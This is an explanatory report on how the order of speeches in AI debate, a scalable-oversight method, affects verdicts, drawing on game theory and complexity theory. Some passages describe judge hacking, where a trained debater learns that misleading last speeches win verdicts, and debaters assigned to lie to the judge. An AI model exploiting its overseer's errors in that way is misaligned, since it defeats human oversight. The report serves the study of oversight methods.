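# Turn order in AI debate: how the sequence of openings, rebuttals and closing speeches shapes the outcome

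## How a judged debate works and what its turn order decides

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two models debate the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models that know more than the people training them. Every version needs a turn order, a set of rules for when each debater speaks, who speaks last, and what each debater has read before speaking.

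Debate is meant to address an incentive problem in how language models are trained. Much of that training involves scoring a model's outputs and adjusting the model towards those that scored well, so it learns to produce outputs that the scorer rates highly. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates that OpenAI staged between people in late 2019, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying her by how good her answers look to a layperson. She would then have little incentive to answer correctly. Researchers call the search for a way around this problem scalable oversight, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists debate among the primary approaches to it.

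Debate assumes that a judge who cannot check an answer can often check an argument about it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of the program can show a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score. The game follows a single path through the tree of possible games, but because both players were trying to win, that path is evidence about the whole tree. OpenAI's summary of the idea describes a similar process with words instead of moves, in which the debaters narrow their disagreement until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle directly.

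Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate in words, about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops listening after Alice's objection picks Alaska, but would pick Bali after hearing Bob's reply. Irving and colleagues therefore say the debate should continue until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels certain earlier. Real protocols have a fixed number of turns, though, so one debater has to speak last.

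In a judged debate, one debater's gain is the other's loss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take eight independent votes from a judge model on each debate and reward each debater with its share of the votes. A debater that gets six votes receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Because the two rewards always sum to 1, this is strictly a constant-sum game rather than a zero-sum one, but the best strategies are the same. Neither debater is rewarded directly for being right. The hope is that being right is the easiest way to win, which requires that lying in a debate be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and leave the question of where it holds to experiment.

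To learn whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. In a common set-up described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the consultant has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and has an even chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think assigning answers this way can make consultancy look worse than it is, because the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would never have given. They prefer open consultancy, where the model argues for its own answer. Consultancy also has a turn order of sorts, and *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) covers versions in which the consultant opens and versions in which the judge does.

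(The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually means something else, namely models that discuss a shared task and then settle it, most often by a vote. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, review 141 studies of that kind.)

### One verdict, or a training signal

The most obvious way to use debate is to run one on a hard question and act on the verdict. According to Arcadia Alignment, a group that published its first debate experiments in 2026, most public experiments have examined this use. They test whether a judge who reads a debate reaches better verdicts.

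Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training game. Both debaters see a question and state an answer, then take turns making statements. The judge reads everything and names a winner, which determines the reward. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate. Kenton and colleagues follow this plan, with one model playing both debaters under different prompts and a smaller model, which they never update, as the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also uses debate to supply the reward, as part of a longer argument about safety. It considers systems whose work people cannot check, in the hope that the reward will make them more honest.

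In training, every speech after the first exists to put pressure on the first. Arcadia Alignment therefore track how often the optimised debater's own answers are correct, and care less about the judge's accuracy for its own sake. A badly chosen turn order also does more harm in training. A misleading last speech can spoil one verdict in a single debate, but over a long training run the model can learn that such speeches win and produce more of them. This is a case of judge hacking, which means winning more verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

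The direction of the errors matters as well. Elasky and colleagues point out that when a judge accepts a wrong answer, training teaches the model that flawed reasoning will do, whereas a wrongly rejected answer only loses the reward it deserved. If the last word carries extra weight with the judge, then giving it to the side defending the answer should produce more of the damaging kind of error, and giving it to the attacker more of the other kind. (That is an "if"; whether the last word does carry extra weight is a question for experiments.)

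Full training runs take a lot of compute, so Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-n as a substitute. It samples n speeches, has the judge score them all, and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Who chooses the sides

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be free to argue for any answer, including the same one, so that no debater would be assigned to fool the judge and rewarded for doing it. But in their own experiment they made one debater honest and the other a liar in advance, because the honest debater's win rate then directly measures whether honesty is a winning strategy. Barnes and colleagues also assigned the sides, with one person defending the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one.

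Researchers working with language models have continued to assign sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater one of two opposing statements, and its prompt forbids them to concede. According to Kenton and colleagues, debaters in Anthropic's autumn 2023 progress update and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had a 50% chance of having to argue for the incorrect answer.

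The alternative is to have one debater, the proposer, write its own answer and the other, the critic, assess it. This suits real tasks better, since a request for a proof or a program doesn't come with two candidate answers. Studies differ in how much freedom they give the critic. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes an "open" debate, in which one debater picks its position and the other must oppose it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's reward also sets it against the proposer, because it receives 1 − r however good the answer is. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, in which case both can win or both can lose, so the game isn't zero-sum.

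When an experimenter assigns the sides, either side can speak first, so a coin flip or a second debate with the order reversed will spread any advantage of speaking first or last across both sides. Individual verdicts may still be wrong, but turn order will not push them all toward the same side. A proposer and a critic cannot swap places, because the critic has nothing to assess until the proposer has spoken. If each speaks only once, the critic always speaks last and gets any benefit that comes from it.

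### What changes when the order changes

Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat in March, and the judge has no time to read her ninety-page lease. Clause 14 allows tenants to leave after a year. Clause 31 removes that right from anyone who accepted a rent-free month, which she did. A later amendment deleted clause 31, so she may leave. Ana has to argue that the tenant may leave, Ben has to argue that she may not, and each gets one short speech.

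If Ana goes first, she cites clause 14 and stops, because she cannot know which of a dozen possible objections Ben will raise and has no room to answer them all. Ben reads her speech and accurately quotes clause 31, along with the rent-free month, but leaves out the amendment. The last thing the judge reads is a precise quotation that nobody has disputed, and the judge wrongly finds for Ben.

If Ben goes first instead, he has to cite clause 31, because he has no case without it. Ana, who has read his speech, responds with the amendment and then clause 14, and the judge rules for her.

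The lease and the debaters are the same in both runs, but what each debater knew when it spoke differs. Ana had to see the objection that mattered before she could focus on it. Knowing what is still to come also has an effect, because a debater that expects a reply has a reason to write differently from one that doesn't. Kenton and colleagues tell their proposer that an opponent will search its solution for any error, and debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are prompted to leave out closing summaries because more rounds will follow.

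The argument from clause 31 also went unanswered in one run and was rebutted in the other, where Ana spoke last. Letting Ana speak last still isn't a good rule, because if the amendment had covered only the ground-floor shops, her closing speech would have been the misleading one and Ben would have had no turn left to point that out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* describes the general problem that when debaters speak in sequence, only the second speaker can rebut the other's final argument. A debater's last-mover advantage is whatever it gains from speaking when its opponent can no longer reply.

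Finally, the judge read the speeches in a different order. Some judges may favour whatever they read first or last, regardless of content, which is called a position effect. In the lease debate, the reading order changed along with the other two things, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone which of the three changes affected the outcome.

Other designs separate these effects. If Ana gets a short rebuttal after Ben's speech in the first run, she can answer the point about clause 31, while Ben still has all the information he had before. If both write at the same time, neither can tailor a speech to the other's or answer it, but the judge must still read one speech first. An experimenter can show the speeches in one order to half the judges and in the reverse order to the rest. Any difference between the verdicts is then a pure position effect, because the speeches are the same. It therefore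 helps to distinguish the speaking order (the order in which debaters write) from the reading order (the order in which the judge reads the speeches).

### A notation for turn patterns

Kenton and colleagues label their formats with one letter per speech, and the same scheme can be applied to the rest of the literature. In A, a proposer's answer goes straight to the judge. AB adds a critic who has read that answer, ABA adds the proposer's rebuttal, and ABAB gives the critic a last reply. Brackets mark simultaneous speeches, so in (AB) neither debater sees the other's speech until both have finished. Where an experimenter has assigned the sides, A is whoever speaks first, so both runs of the lease debate were AB, with Ana speaking first in one and Ben in the other.

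The letters also describe the game that each debater plays. Let $J(a,c)$ be the judge's score for the proposer after answer $a$ and critique $c$. In AB the proposer wants the answer that survives the strongest critique, so with ideal play the outcome is

$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c).$$

A rebuttal $b$ adds one more step and turns this into $\max_a \min_c \max_b J(a,c,b)$. Each A in the pattern is a "max", each B is a "min", and whoever acts further to the right chooses with everything to the left already on the table. (How much a longer string of letters buys in theory is a question about computational complexity.)

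The table gives the patterns in the main studies whose formats this report compares.

| Study | Turn pattern | Who speaks last | Sides assigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018, general proposal | Both state answers, then ABAB… up to a limit | B, if the number of statements is even | No |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018, digit experiment | Both state labels, then ABAB or ABABAB | B | Yes, one honest and one lying |
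| Barnes and colleagues, late 2019, later rules | (AB)(AB) in each round: arguments, then objections | Neither | Yes, one honest and one dishonest |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024 | Repeated AB, or repeated (AB) | B, or neither | Yes, except in open debate, where one debater picks |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | AB(AB)(AB), or AB alone | Neither, or B | No, and the critic may agree |
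| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | A, AB, ABA | A, B, A | No, but the critic must oppose |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | A, AB, ABA | A, B, A | No, but the critic's reward opposes the answer |
| *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) | AB, repeated n times | B | No, but the critic must oppose |

Turn orders written with the same letters can involve very different speeches. In the digit experiment, a turn reveals one pixel of a handwritten numeral, and a pixel cannot be false. Barnes and colleagues allow 250 characters for an argument. Kenton and colleagues cap critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but put no such cap on the proposer's solution. Motger and colleagues write that comparisons across studies of group discussion between models are unreliable when authors leave such design choices unstated, and the same is true of debate. If ABA does better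 than AB in one study and no better in another, the cause may be the length of the speeches or the critic's freedom rather than the extra turn.

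## Speaking in turn or at the same time

Turn order can change the outcome even when the judge shows no position effect. Suppose debaters A and B defend different answers, and each can make only one of two available arguments. The table gives the probability that the judge assigns to A's answer for each pair of arguments, which A wants to be high and B wants to be low.

| | B's first argument | B's second argument |
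|---|---|---|
| A's first argument | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A's second argument | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If A speaks first, B reads A's argument and picks the reply that hurts it more. A's first argument then ends at 0.3 and its second at 0.4, so A uses the second. If B speaks first, A picks its reply after reading B's argument. B's first argument then ends at 0.7 and its second at 0.6, so B uses the second. The judge therefore leans towards B's answer when A speaks first and towards A's when B speaks first, though the facts are the same and nobody has made a mistake.

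When both debaters write at once, neither can safely use the same argument every time, because an opponent who predicted it could prepare the best reply. Say A uses its first argument with probability $p$. Its expected score is $0.7p + 0.4(1-p)$ against B's first argument and $0.3p + 0.6(1-p)$ against B's second. Both equal 0.5 at $p = 1/3$, and any other $p$ lowers A's expected score against one of B's arguments. By the same calculation, B should use each of its arguments half the time, which limits A's expected score to 0.5.

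That 0.5 is an average, and no single debate ends there. One might end at 0.7 and the next at 0.3. If the judge picks the more likely answer, A wins half the debates whether or not A is right. Writing at the same time removes the advantage of speaking second, but chance then decides who wins.

For any such table $J$, the three results come in the same order:

$$\max_a \min_b J(a,b) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \min_b \max_a J(a,b).$$

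The left side is what A gets by speaking first, the right side is what A gets by speaking second, and $v$, the value of the simultaneous game, is what A can secure on average by randomising. The inequalities hold because a debater who speaks second can always ignore the other speech and argue as it would have without reading it, so reading it can't make the debater worse off.

The gap disappears when there is a pair of arguments that neither debater would want to switch from after seeing the other's. Game theorists call such a pair a saddle point. If A's first argument scored 0.65 instead of 0.3 against B's second, A would use its first argument whatever B said, B would use its second, and the score would be 0.65 in all three arrangements.

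Something similar happens in contests that involve no arguments. In *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, Deng, Fu and colleagues study rivals who arrive one after another and compete for a prize, each seeing how much effort earlier arrivals made. Those who move later always have a larger expected payoff than those who move earlier.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, based a model of whole debates on this inequality. In its general form, both debaters know the true state of the world, give their answers at the same time, and then take turns arguing. The judge can make one check on the world, gives the debaters scores that sum to zero, and adopts the answer of whichever debater scored higher. The debate error is the distance between that answer and the truth.

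Feature debate is a simple version that they could solve. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of those features, also between 0 and 1. (The model for this was the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues, where the features are pixels.) The rules are:

- Each debater names an answer, $a_1$ or $a_2$, between 0 and 1.
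- A random draw decides who argues first, and the debaters then alternate until each has made $N$ arguments.
- An argument reveals one feature that nobody has revealed yet. Debaters don't lie about features, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it and penalise the liar.
- The judge's final belief $\hat f$ is the expected value of $f$ given the $2N$ revealed features.
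- Debater 1 receives $|\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$, and debater 2 receives the negative of that.

So a debater gets a higher reward the closer the judge's belief is to its own answer and the further it is from its opponent's. The judge updates her belief correctly, except that she treats the features as if they were chosen at random, rather than by two debaters with a stake in the outcome.

Once both debaters have answered, one wants to raise $\hat f$ and the other wants to lower it. Let $L$ be the final belief under best play if the debater who wants to raise it argues first, and $H$ the final belief if that debater argues second. As in the small table, $L \le H$. Kovařík and Carey prove that, with a random order, the best answers are exactly those between $L$ and $H$. Their last-mover corollary is that if both answers lie in that range, the debater who argues second gains $|a_1 - a_2|$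 and the other loses the same amount.

The width of the range, $\delta = H - L$, also limits how accurate the debate can be. The debaters have no reason to prefer one answer in the range to another, and at least one end is $\delta/2$ or more from the truth. Optimal debaters can therefore give an answer at least $\delta/2$ from the truth. Their worst possible error is exactly $\delta/2$ when the truth is at the midpoint and larger otherwise, though two debaters who both named the truth would produce no error.

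Suppose, as an extreme case, that a debate is about whether the number of broken lights in a very large building is odd. The judge expects nearly every light to work, but all are broken. Each time a debater reveals a broken light, the judge assumes it is the last one and switches between being nearly certain that the number is even and nearly certain that it is odd. Whoever argues last always wins, by revealing one more broken light if that helps and mentioning something irrelevant if it doesn't, and $\delta$ is close to 1. Kovařík and Carey describe the abstract version of this example and call such debates unstable.

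They worry little about the unfairness itself, because a designer can draw lots for the order or have both sides argue at once. They want to use it as a warning sign, with the rule of thumb that if reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### What the rule of thumb can detect

The rule is easiest to apply when an experimenter assigns the answers 1 and 0 and runs each question in both orders. The debater defending 1 then receives $2\hat f - 1$, so switching the order changes its payoff by twice as much as it changes the judge's belief. Under best play, the change in belief is $\delta$. Suppose the judge's belief is 0.35 in one order and 0.75 in the other. At least one of those debates then left her 0.2 or more away from the truth, whatever the truth is.

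That last step doesn't depend on any theory of debate, so it would hold even if the debaters were careless or the judge favoured whatever she read last. A large gap is therefore good evidence of error, provided the experimenter repeats the debates enough to rule out noise. It is weaker evidence of the error's source, since a position effect in the judge would also produce a gap. If only the verdict counts, a large gap in belief may not matter, because a judge whose belief in an answer moves from 0.6 to 0.9 names the same answer both times.

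If the debaters choose their own answers, they may choose the same one. Neither then has anything to win from the other, so reversing the order changes neither payoff, however wide the range between $L$ and $H$.

Two of Kovařík and Carey's results imply that a small gap between speaking orders is poor evidence that a debate is working. The first concerns claims that take many facts to establish. Suppose a machine has eleven parts, all of them sound, and the debate is about whether every part is sound. Each debater gets ten arguments. The honest debater can show that ten parts are sound, while its opponent uses its turns to state irrelevant facts. If the judge gives an unexamined part only a 1% chance of being sound, she ends up giving a 1% chance that all eleven are sound, whichever debater speaks first, though the correct answer is 100%.

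The same thing can happen when every argument is an independent piece of evidence. Each debater then does best to use its strongest arguments whatever the other says, so $L = H$. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each side gets one argument. A has two facts that each multiply the odds in its favour by four, and B has ten facts that each halve them. In either order, the judge hears one fact from each side and ends at two to one for A, or about 67%. All twelve facts together would put the odds at 64 to 1 against A. Reversing the order doesn't expose the error, because the limit of one argument per side caused it.

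The gap closes for a good reason when each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. Neither can then keep the judge from the truth, so $L$ and $H$ both equal the true value. An experimenter who finds no gap can't tell from that alone which of these situations she is in.

Real debaters may also show no gap where better ones would. Kovařík and Carey mention that anchoring and framing could favour the first speaker in some realistic debates, which could cancel out an advantage to the last. Weak debaters may fail to exploit the final turn, or fail to foresee the reply when they speak first. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that language models judge their own position well. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates among ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely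 it was to win. The average estimate rose from 73% after the openings to 83% at the end, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more. A model that misjudges its position that badly may still write good replies, but it would be optimistic to assume that it plays as the theorems require. The rule is therefore useful for catching bad debates, but I would be wary of using it to certify good ones.

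### A judge who can hear only two arguments

The judge in feature debate takes each argument at face value. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how well a judge could do by deciding in advance how to interpret what she hears. In one of their examples, two people argue about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day, and the judge wants to pick the channel that most of the reports favour. Both debaters know all five reports. The judge has time for two arguments, each of which cites one report that favours the speaker's own side. Debaters cannot misquote a report.

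There are 32 possible sets of reports. Glazer and Rubinstein worked out the rule that gets the fewest of them wrong under each procedure.

| Procedure | A best rule for the judge | Cases wrong, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone cites two reports | A wins if both are from Monday to Wednesday, or both from Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| A and B each cite one at the same time | A wins unless B cites a day next to A's, counting Friday as next to Monday | 5 |
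| A cites one, then B cites one | A wins unless B cites a day that the rule accepts as an answer to A's | 3 |

(If A alone spoke and the judge accepted any two favourable reports, she would get ten cases wrong.)

In the sequential version, B must answer Monday with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday or Friday, Wednesday with Thursday, Thursday with Tuesday or Friday, and Friday with Monday or Thursday. If A cites Tuesday and B can cite neither Wednesday nor Friday, B has effectively admitted that A's channel also won those two days, which gives A three days and a majority. The judge learns about three reports from one citation and a failed reply.

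When both debaters speak at once, B doesn't know which day it has to answer, so its failure to cite the right one is much weaker evidence. In ten of the 32 cases, both debaters have to guess, as in the two-by-two table, and the judge is wrong half the time, which accounts for the five errors. Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, argues that speaking in turn makes it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" the other.

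This advantage is fragile, however. No actual judge follows a rule like the one about weekdays, and Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that this is because people state such rules in ordinary language. In another of their examples, the evidence concerns five cities, two in the Far East. Under the best sequential rule that uses only that distinction, B must answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule produces seven errors, while an equally simple rule for a single speaker produces four. The sequential game also has a natural equilibrium with seven errors when the judge cannot commit to a rule beforehand and draws the best conclusion she can.

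Speaking in turn works much better if A may make a claim without proving it. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a debate in which A lists three days and B wins only by citing a report in its own favour from one of them. The judge is then never wrong. If A's channel won at least three days, A lists three of those and B has nothing to cite. If it won fewer, any list of three must include a day that B's channel won, which B can cite. The same rule fails when both speak at once. Suppose A's channel won two days and A adds a third at random. B has to pick one of its own three days without seeing A's list, so it catches the false one only a third of the time.

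This is close to the AB format, in which a proposer makes a large claim and a critic answers with one targeted refutation. But it works because a report settles the matter for that day. In the lease debate, Ben quoted clause 31 accurately but in a misleading way, and only a further reply could show that it was misleading.

Speaking in turn can also help one side for reasons unrelated to truth. Blanchenay describes unfinished work by Levy and Razin in which two debaters bid for two slots of a judge's attention. One debater argues for a simple option that the judge can understand in one slot, and the other argues for a complicated option that needs both. When the slots are bid for one after the other, the debater with the simple option always wins. The opponent can see that even after winning the first slot, they would have to bid heavily against an equally matched rival for the second, so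 they don't bid at all. When both debaters bid for the two slots at once, the simple option wins only three times in four. The ranking can reverse if the judge has more attention to give and tends to prefer the complicated option once she understands both. This is a worry for oversight when a true answer takes two speeches to explain and a false one takes only one.

### Senders with no limit on what they reveal

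Economists who drop the limit on speech tend to favour having both sides speak at the same time. In models of Bayesian persuasion, each sender decides what evidence to produce, and the judge updates correctly on everything she sees. A sender might, for instance, commission a study designed to reveal anything from nothing to the whole truth, but it cannot hide the result. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) shows that senders who move in sequence can never produce a more informative equilibrium than senders who move at the same time. With only two possible states of the world, simultaneous persuasion is always at least as informative.

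In one sequential model, any equilibrium outcome can arise with the first sender supplying all the information, revealing just enough that no later sender wants to add anything. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, attribute the weakness of sequential disclosure to what senders learn about each other. If the first sender keeps quiet, the second can see that and keep quiet too. When they report at the same time, each may disclose a fact simply because it expects the other to.

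Yet in another set of slides on the same work, Hu and Sobel call this full-disclosure equilibrium "silly". A sender who expects the other to disclose everything loses nothing by doing the same, but would do better to hold back if there were any chance that the other would hold back too. Once they rule out strategies that are never better than an alternative and sometimes worse, full disclosure typically disappears. In *Getting Permission*, Hu and Sobel (2022) reach a similar result for a manager who needs one expert's support before going ahead with a project. Only the experts' favourite outcome survives, and a sequential procedure can produce the same outcome.

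Those experts share an interest in keeping some information from the manager. Debaters who split a fixed reward don't, although a critic who can share a win with the proposer, as in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, might. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) study senders with opposed interests, a case closer to most AI debate. They find that when the senders move at the same time, they reveal the truth in every equilibrium for most preferences they might have, and for a wider set of preferences than when they move in sequence.

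Speaking in turn can still bring out the whole truth in a simple zero-sum case. Suppose the judge gives debater A's answer a 60% chance of being right and will choose the likelier of two answers. If A speaks first and reveals nothing because it is already ahead, debater B can commission a test that proves A right about 20% of the time and otherwise leaves the judge just under 50%, so A wins only about one debate in five. If A reveals everything, it wins 60% of the time, and no vaguer disclosure does better.

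The disagreement with Glazer and Rubinstein stems largely from different assumptions about how much one speech can convey. Li and Norman acknowledge that their model has no natural limit on this. Ravindran and Cui find that their own result fails when senders have very few tests to choose from, and that competition can then even leave the judge less informed. AI debates are closer to the two-argument model because they have word limits and judges who miss things. However, they lack that model's carefully designed rule for interpreting replies, so its count of three errors against five doesn't predict how a language model judge would perform.

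The effect of speaking order also depends on what each debater knows. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) models senders who each know only part of the truth. A later sender can learn about the world from an earlier one's signal, so an earlier sender who expects its signal to be used against it has a reason to reveal less. Debaters with different documents or tools could face this problem, though two copies of one model with the same documents would not.

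### Openings together, rebuttals in turn

In a single exchange, a designer has to choose between letting one debater reply to the other and giving both the same information. Having several rounds makes this trade-off less severe, because debaters who write at the same time can still reply one round later. Prasad and Nguyen chose this format for fairness and equal information. Their debaters wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, with both sides writing at the same time in each round. A debater could read everything from earlier rounds but not the opponent's current speech, and its rebuttal had to quote the claim it was attacking. Only the two final speeches went unanswered.

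In a hybrid order, written (AB)AB in the notation above, both debaters write their openings without seeing each other's and then rebut in turn. In the lease debate, Ana would open with clause 14 and Ben with clause 31, and neither could shape an opening around the other's. Ana would then answer clause 31 with the amendment. Ben, rebutting last, could read her answer and respond to it, which he could not do if they wrote their rebuttals at the same time. But if his response were misleading, Ana would have no turn left to correct it.

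Feature debate and the digit experiment are both hybrids of this kind. Elasky and colleagues do the reverse, with a sequential first round and simultaneous later rounds.

Simultaneous openings don't remove the advantage of rebutting last. If the numbers in the two-by-two table describe the judge's belief after the openings, and rebutting last is worth 0.05 to whichever side does it, A's average result is 0.45 when B rebuts last and 0.55 when A does.

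Openings can also depend on whether the debaters already know who will rebut last. In feature debate with a random order, a debater gains nothing by choosing one answer between $L$ and $H$ over another. Kovařík and Carey show that if the debaters know the order in advance, the one who will argue second does best to flip a coin between $L$ and $H$, which puts it $\delta/2$ ahead on average. Drawing lots after both openings are in removes this reason to open with an extreme answer.

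## How many turns a debate needs in theory

Even with its turns in the right order, a debate can be too short to settle a question. Irving and colleagues study the effect of extra turns by replacing the human judge with a computer program, $H$, which reads the question and the debate and outputs yes or no. $H$ must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length $n$. If $n$ is 100, $n^2$ is 10,000, while the exponential $2^n$ has 31 digits. The debaters have no such limit and always make the best available move. With this judge, the number of turns determines which complexity class, or set of problems, the debate can settle.

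### What each turn adds

Suppose a hospital with 200 doctors wants a rota that it could repair if any ten of them fell ill. A repair may swap some shifts but must obey the rules on rest and qualifications. Checking whether a rota obeys those rules is easy, but finding one that does can be very hard.

A judge with no debaters has to work out alone whether such a rota exists. She can settle the problems in the class P, the ones a program can solve in polynomial time.

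In pattern A, Alice shows the judge a rota and the judge checks it. This covers the problems in NP, where every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues compare this to training a model on human ratings of its answers, where the model can find answers the rater couldn't, as long as the rater recognises a good one. But the hospital needs more than a legal rota, and there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten doctors out of 200, too many for the judge to try.

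In AB, Bob names the ten doctors whose absence would do the most damage. If the hospital can repair the rota without those ten, it can repair it without any other ten, because Bob would have named a worse group if there were one. The judge still has to find out whether a repair exists, which may be as hard as writing a rota from scratch. AB is enough only if repairs are easy to find, for example when the hospital fills every gap from a numbered standby list.

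In ABA, Alice replies with the repaired rota, and the judge only has to check it. The debate now settles the hospital's question, which in symbols is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\;\; H(q,x,y,z)=1.$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". So the claim is that there is a rota $x$ such that, for every group $y$ of ten absent doctors, there is a repair $z$ that the judge accepts. If no such rota exists, whatever rota Alice opens with, Bob can name ten absences that she can't repair.

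These symbols are called quantifiers, and each turn adds one. When the judge can only give a score of 1 or 0, they are equivalent to the "max" and "min" in the earlier notation.

| Pattern | What the debate can establish | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No debaters | $H(q)$ | P |
| A | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| AB | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| ABA | $\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z\; H(q,x,y,z)$ | $\Sigma_3$P |
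| ABAB…, with more turns for longer questions | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

The order of the quantifiers matters as well as their number. If Bob named the absent doctors first and Alice then wrote a rota, she would show only that each group of absences has some rota to suit it. The hospital needs one rota that works for every group, because it has to publish the rota before anyone falls ill.

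Any fixed number of turns reaches one level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number can grow with the length of the question, as some fixed power of it, debate reaches PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. (Nobody has proved that each turn really adds new problems. If P and NP were the same class, every fixed number of turns would reach only P, but most complexity theorists doubt that they are.)

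### Halving a dispute

Each exchange can shrink the disagreement, so more turns need not give the judge more to weigh. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. It has to break this total down, and claims that five of them are up to 10. The honest debater contests that claim, since there are only four. The dishonest debater then claims that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the judge can settle the matter by checking those five numbers.

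In the general method that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. Numbers of up to 64 bits give about 18 quintillion candidates, but 64 exchanges are enough. The judge checks that Alice's subtotals add up and tests the number that is left.

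This only works if Bob chooses after hearing the subtotals. If Alice and Bob wrote at the same time, she could put her extra prime in either half and he would have to guess which. Over a range of about a million numbers, he would have to guess right twenty times in a row, a chance of about one in a million. Barnes and colleagues' rules keep this order, since objections come after arguments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies halving to any computation whose steps the judge can check. In its warm-up protocol, Alice claims that a program outputs 1 after $T$ steps, and Bob disputes it.

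1. Alice states the program's full internal state at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half of the computation contains an error.
3. They repeat this on the contested half until one step remains.
4. The judge checks that the states Alice gave are valid ones and carries out the last step herself.

If Alice starts from the right state and claims a wrong result, she must be wrong about at least one half of the computation, so an honest Bob always has a half to contest. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so a million steps shrink to fewer than a thousand after ten exchanges and to a single step after about twenty, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. Doubling the length of the computation adds one exchange.

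Halving also explains why debate reaches PSPACE. A program with $n$ bits of memory has only $2^n$ possible states, so it either stops within $2^n$ steps or loops forever, and about $n$ exchanges will narrow a dispute to one step. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, at least in this basic form, because, as Barnes and colleagues point out, a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work through all the possible debates by backtracking.

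Alice can also cut the computation into more than two pieces at a time, which means fewer turns but longer speeches for her. The arithmetic for a million steps is as follows.

| Pieces per exchange | Exchanges | Intermediate states Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 54 |
| 100 | 3 | 297 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999,999 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a protocol that works as the last row describes. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier ones it depends on. A single exchange then replaces twenty, provided the judge is willing to leave nearly all of Alice's speech unread.

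The number of turns in a debate is therefore separate from the amount the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the reading by counting the bits the judge looks at. They show that any debate with a polynomial-time judge can end with Alice writing out the judge's calculation and Bob pointing to a line that doesn't follow. The judge then reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, $n$. For a question of a million bits, they give a minimum of around 20 if the answer depends on every bit, and an upper bound of 63 if the judge's calculation takes $n^3$ elementary operations.

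### What the full protocol guarantees

Halving fails when the computation involves chance, as it does whenever a task relies on human raters who sometimes disagree. Two honest attempts at the task can reach different halfway states, so Bob has no single correct state to compare with Alice's.

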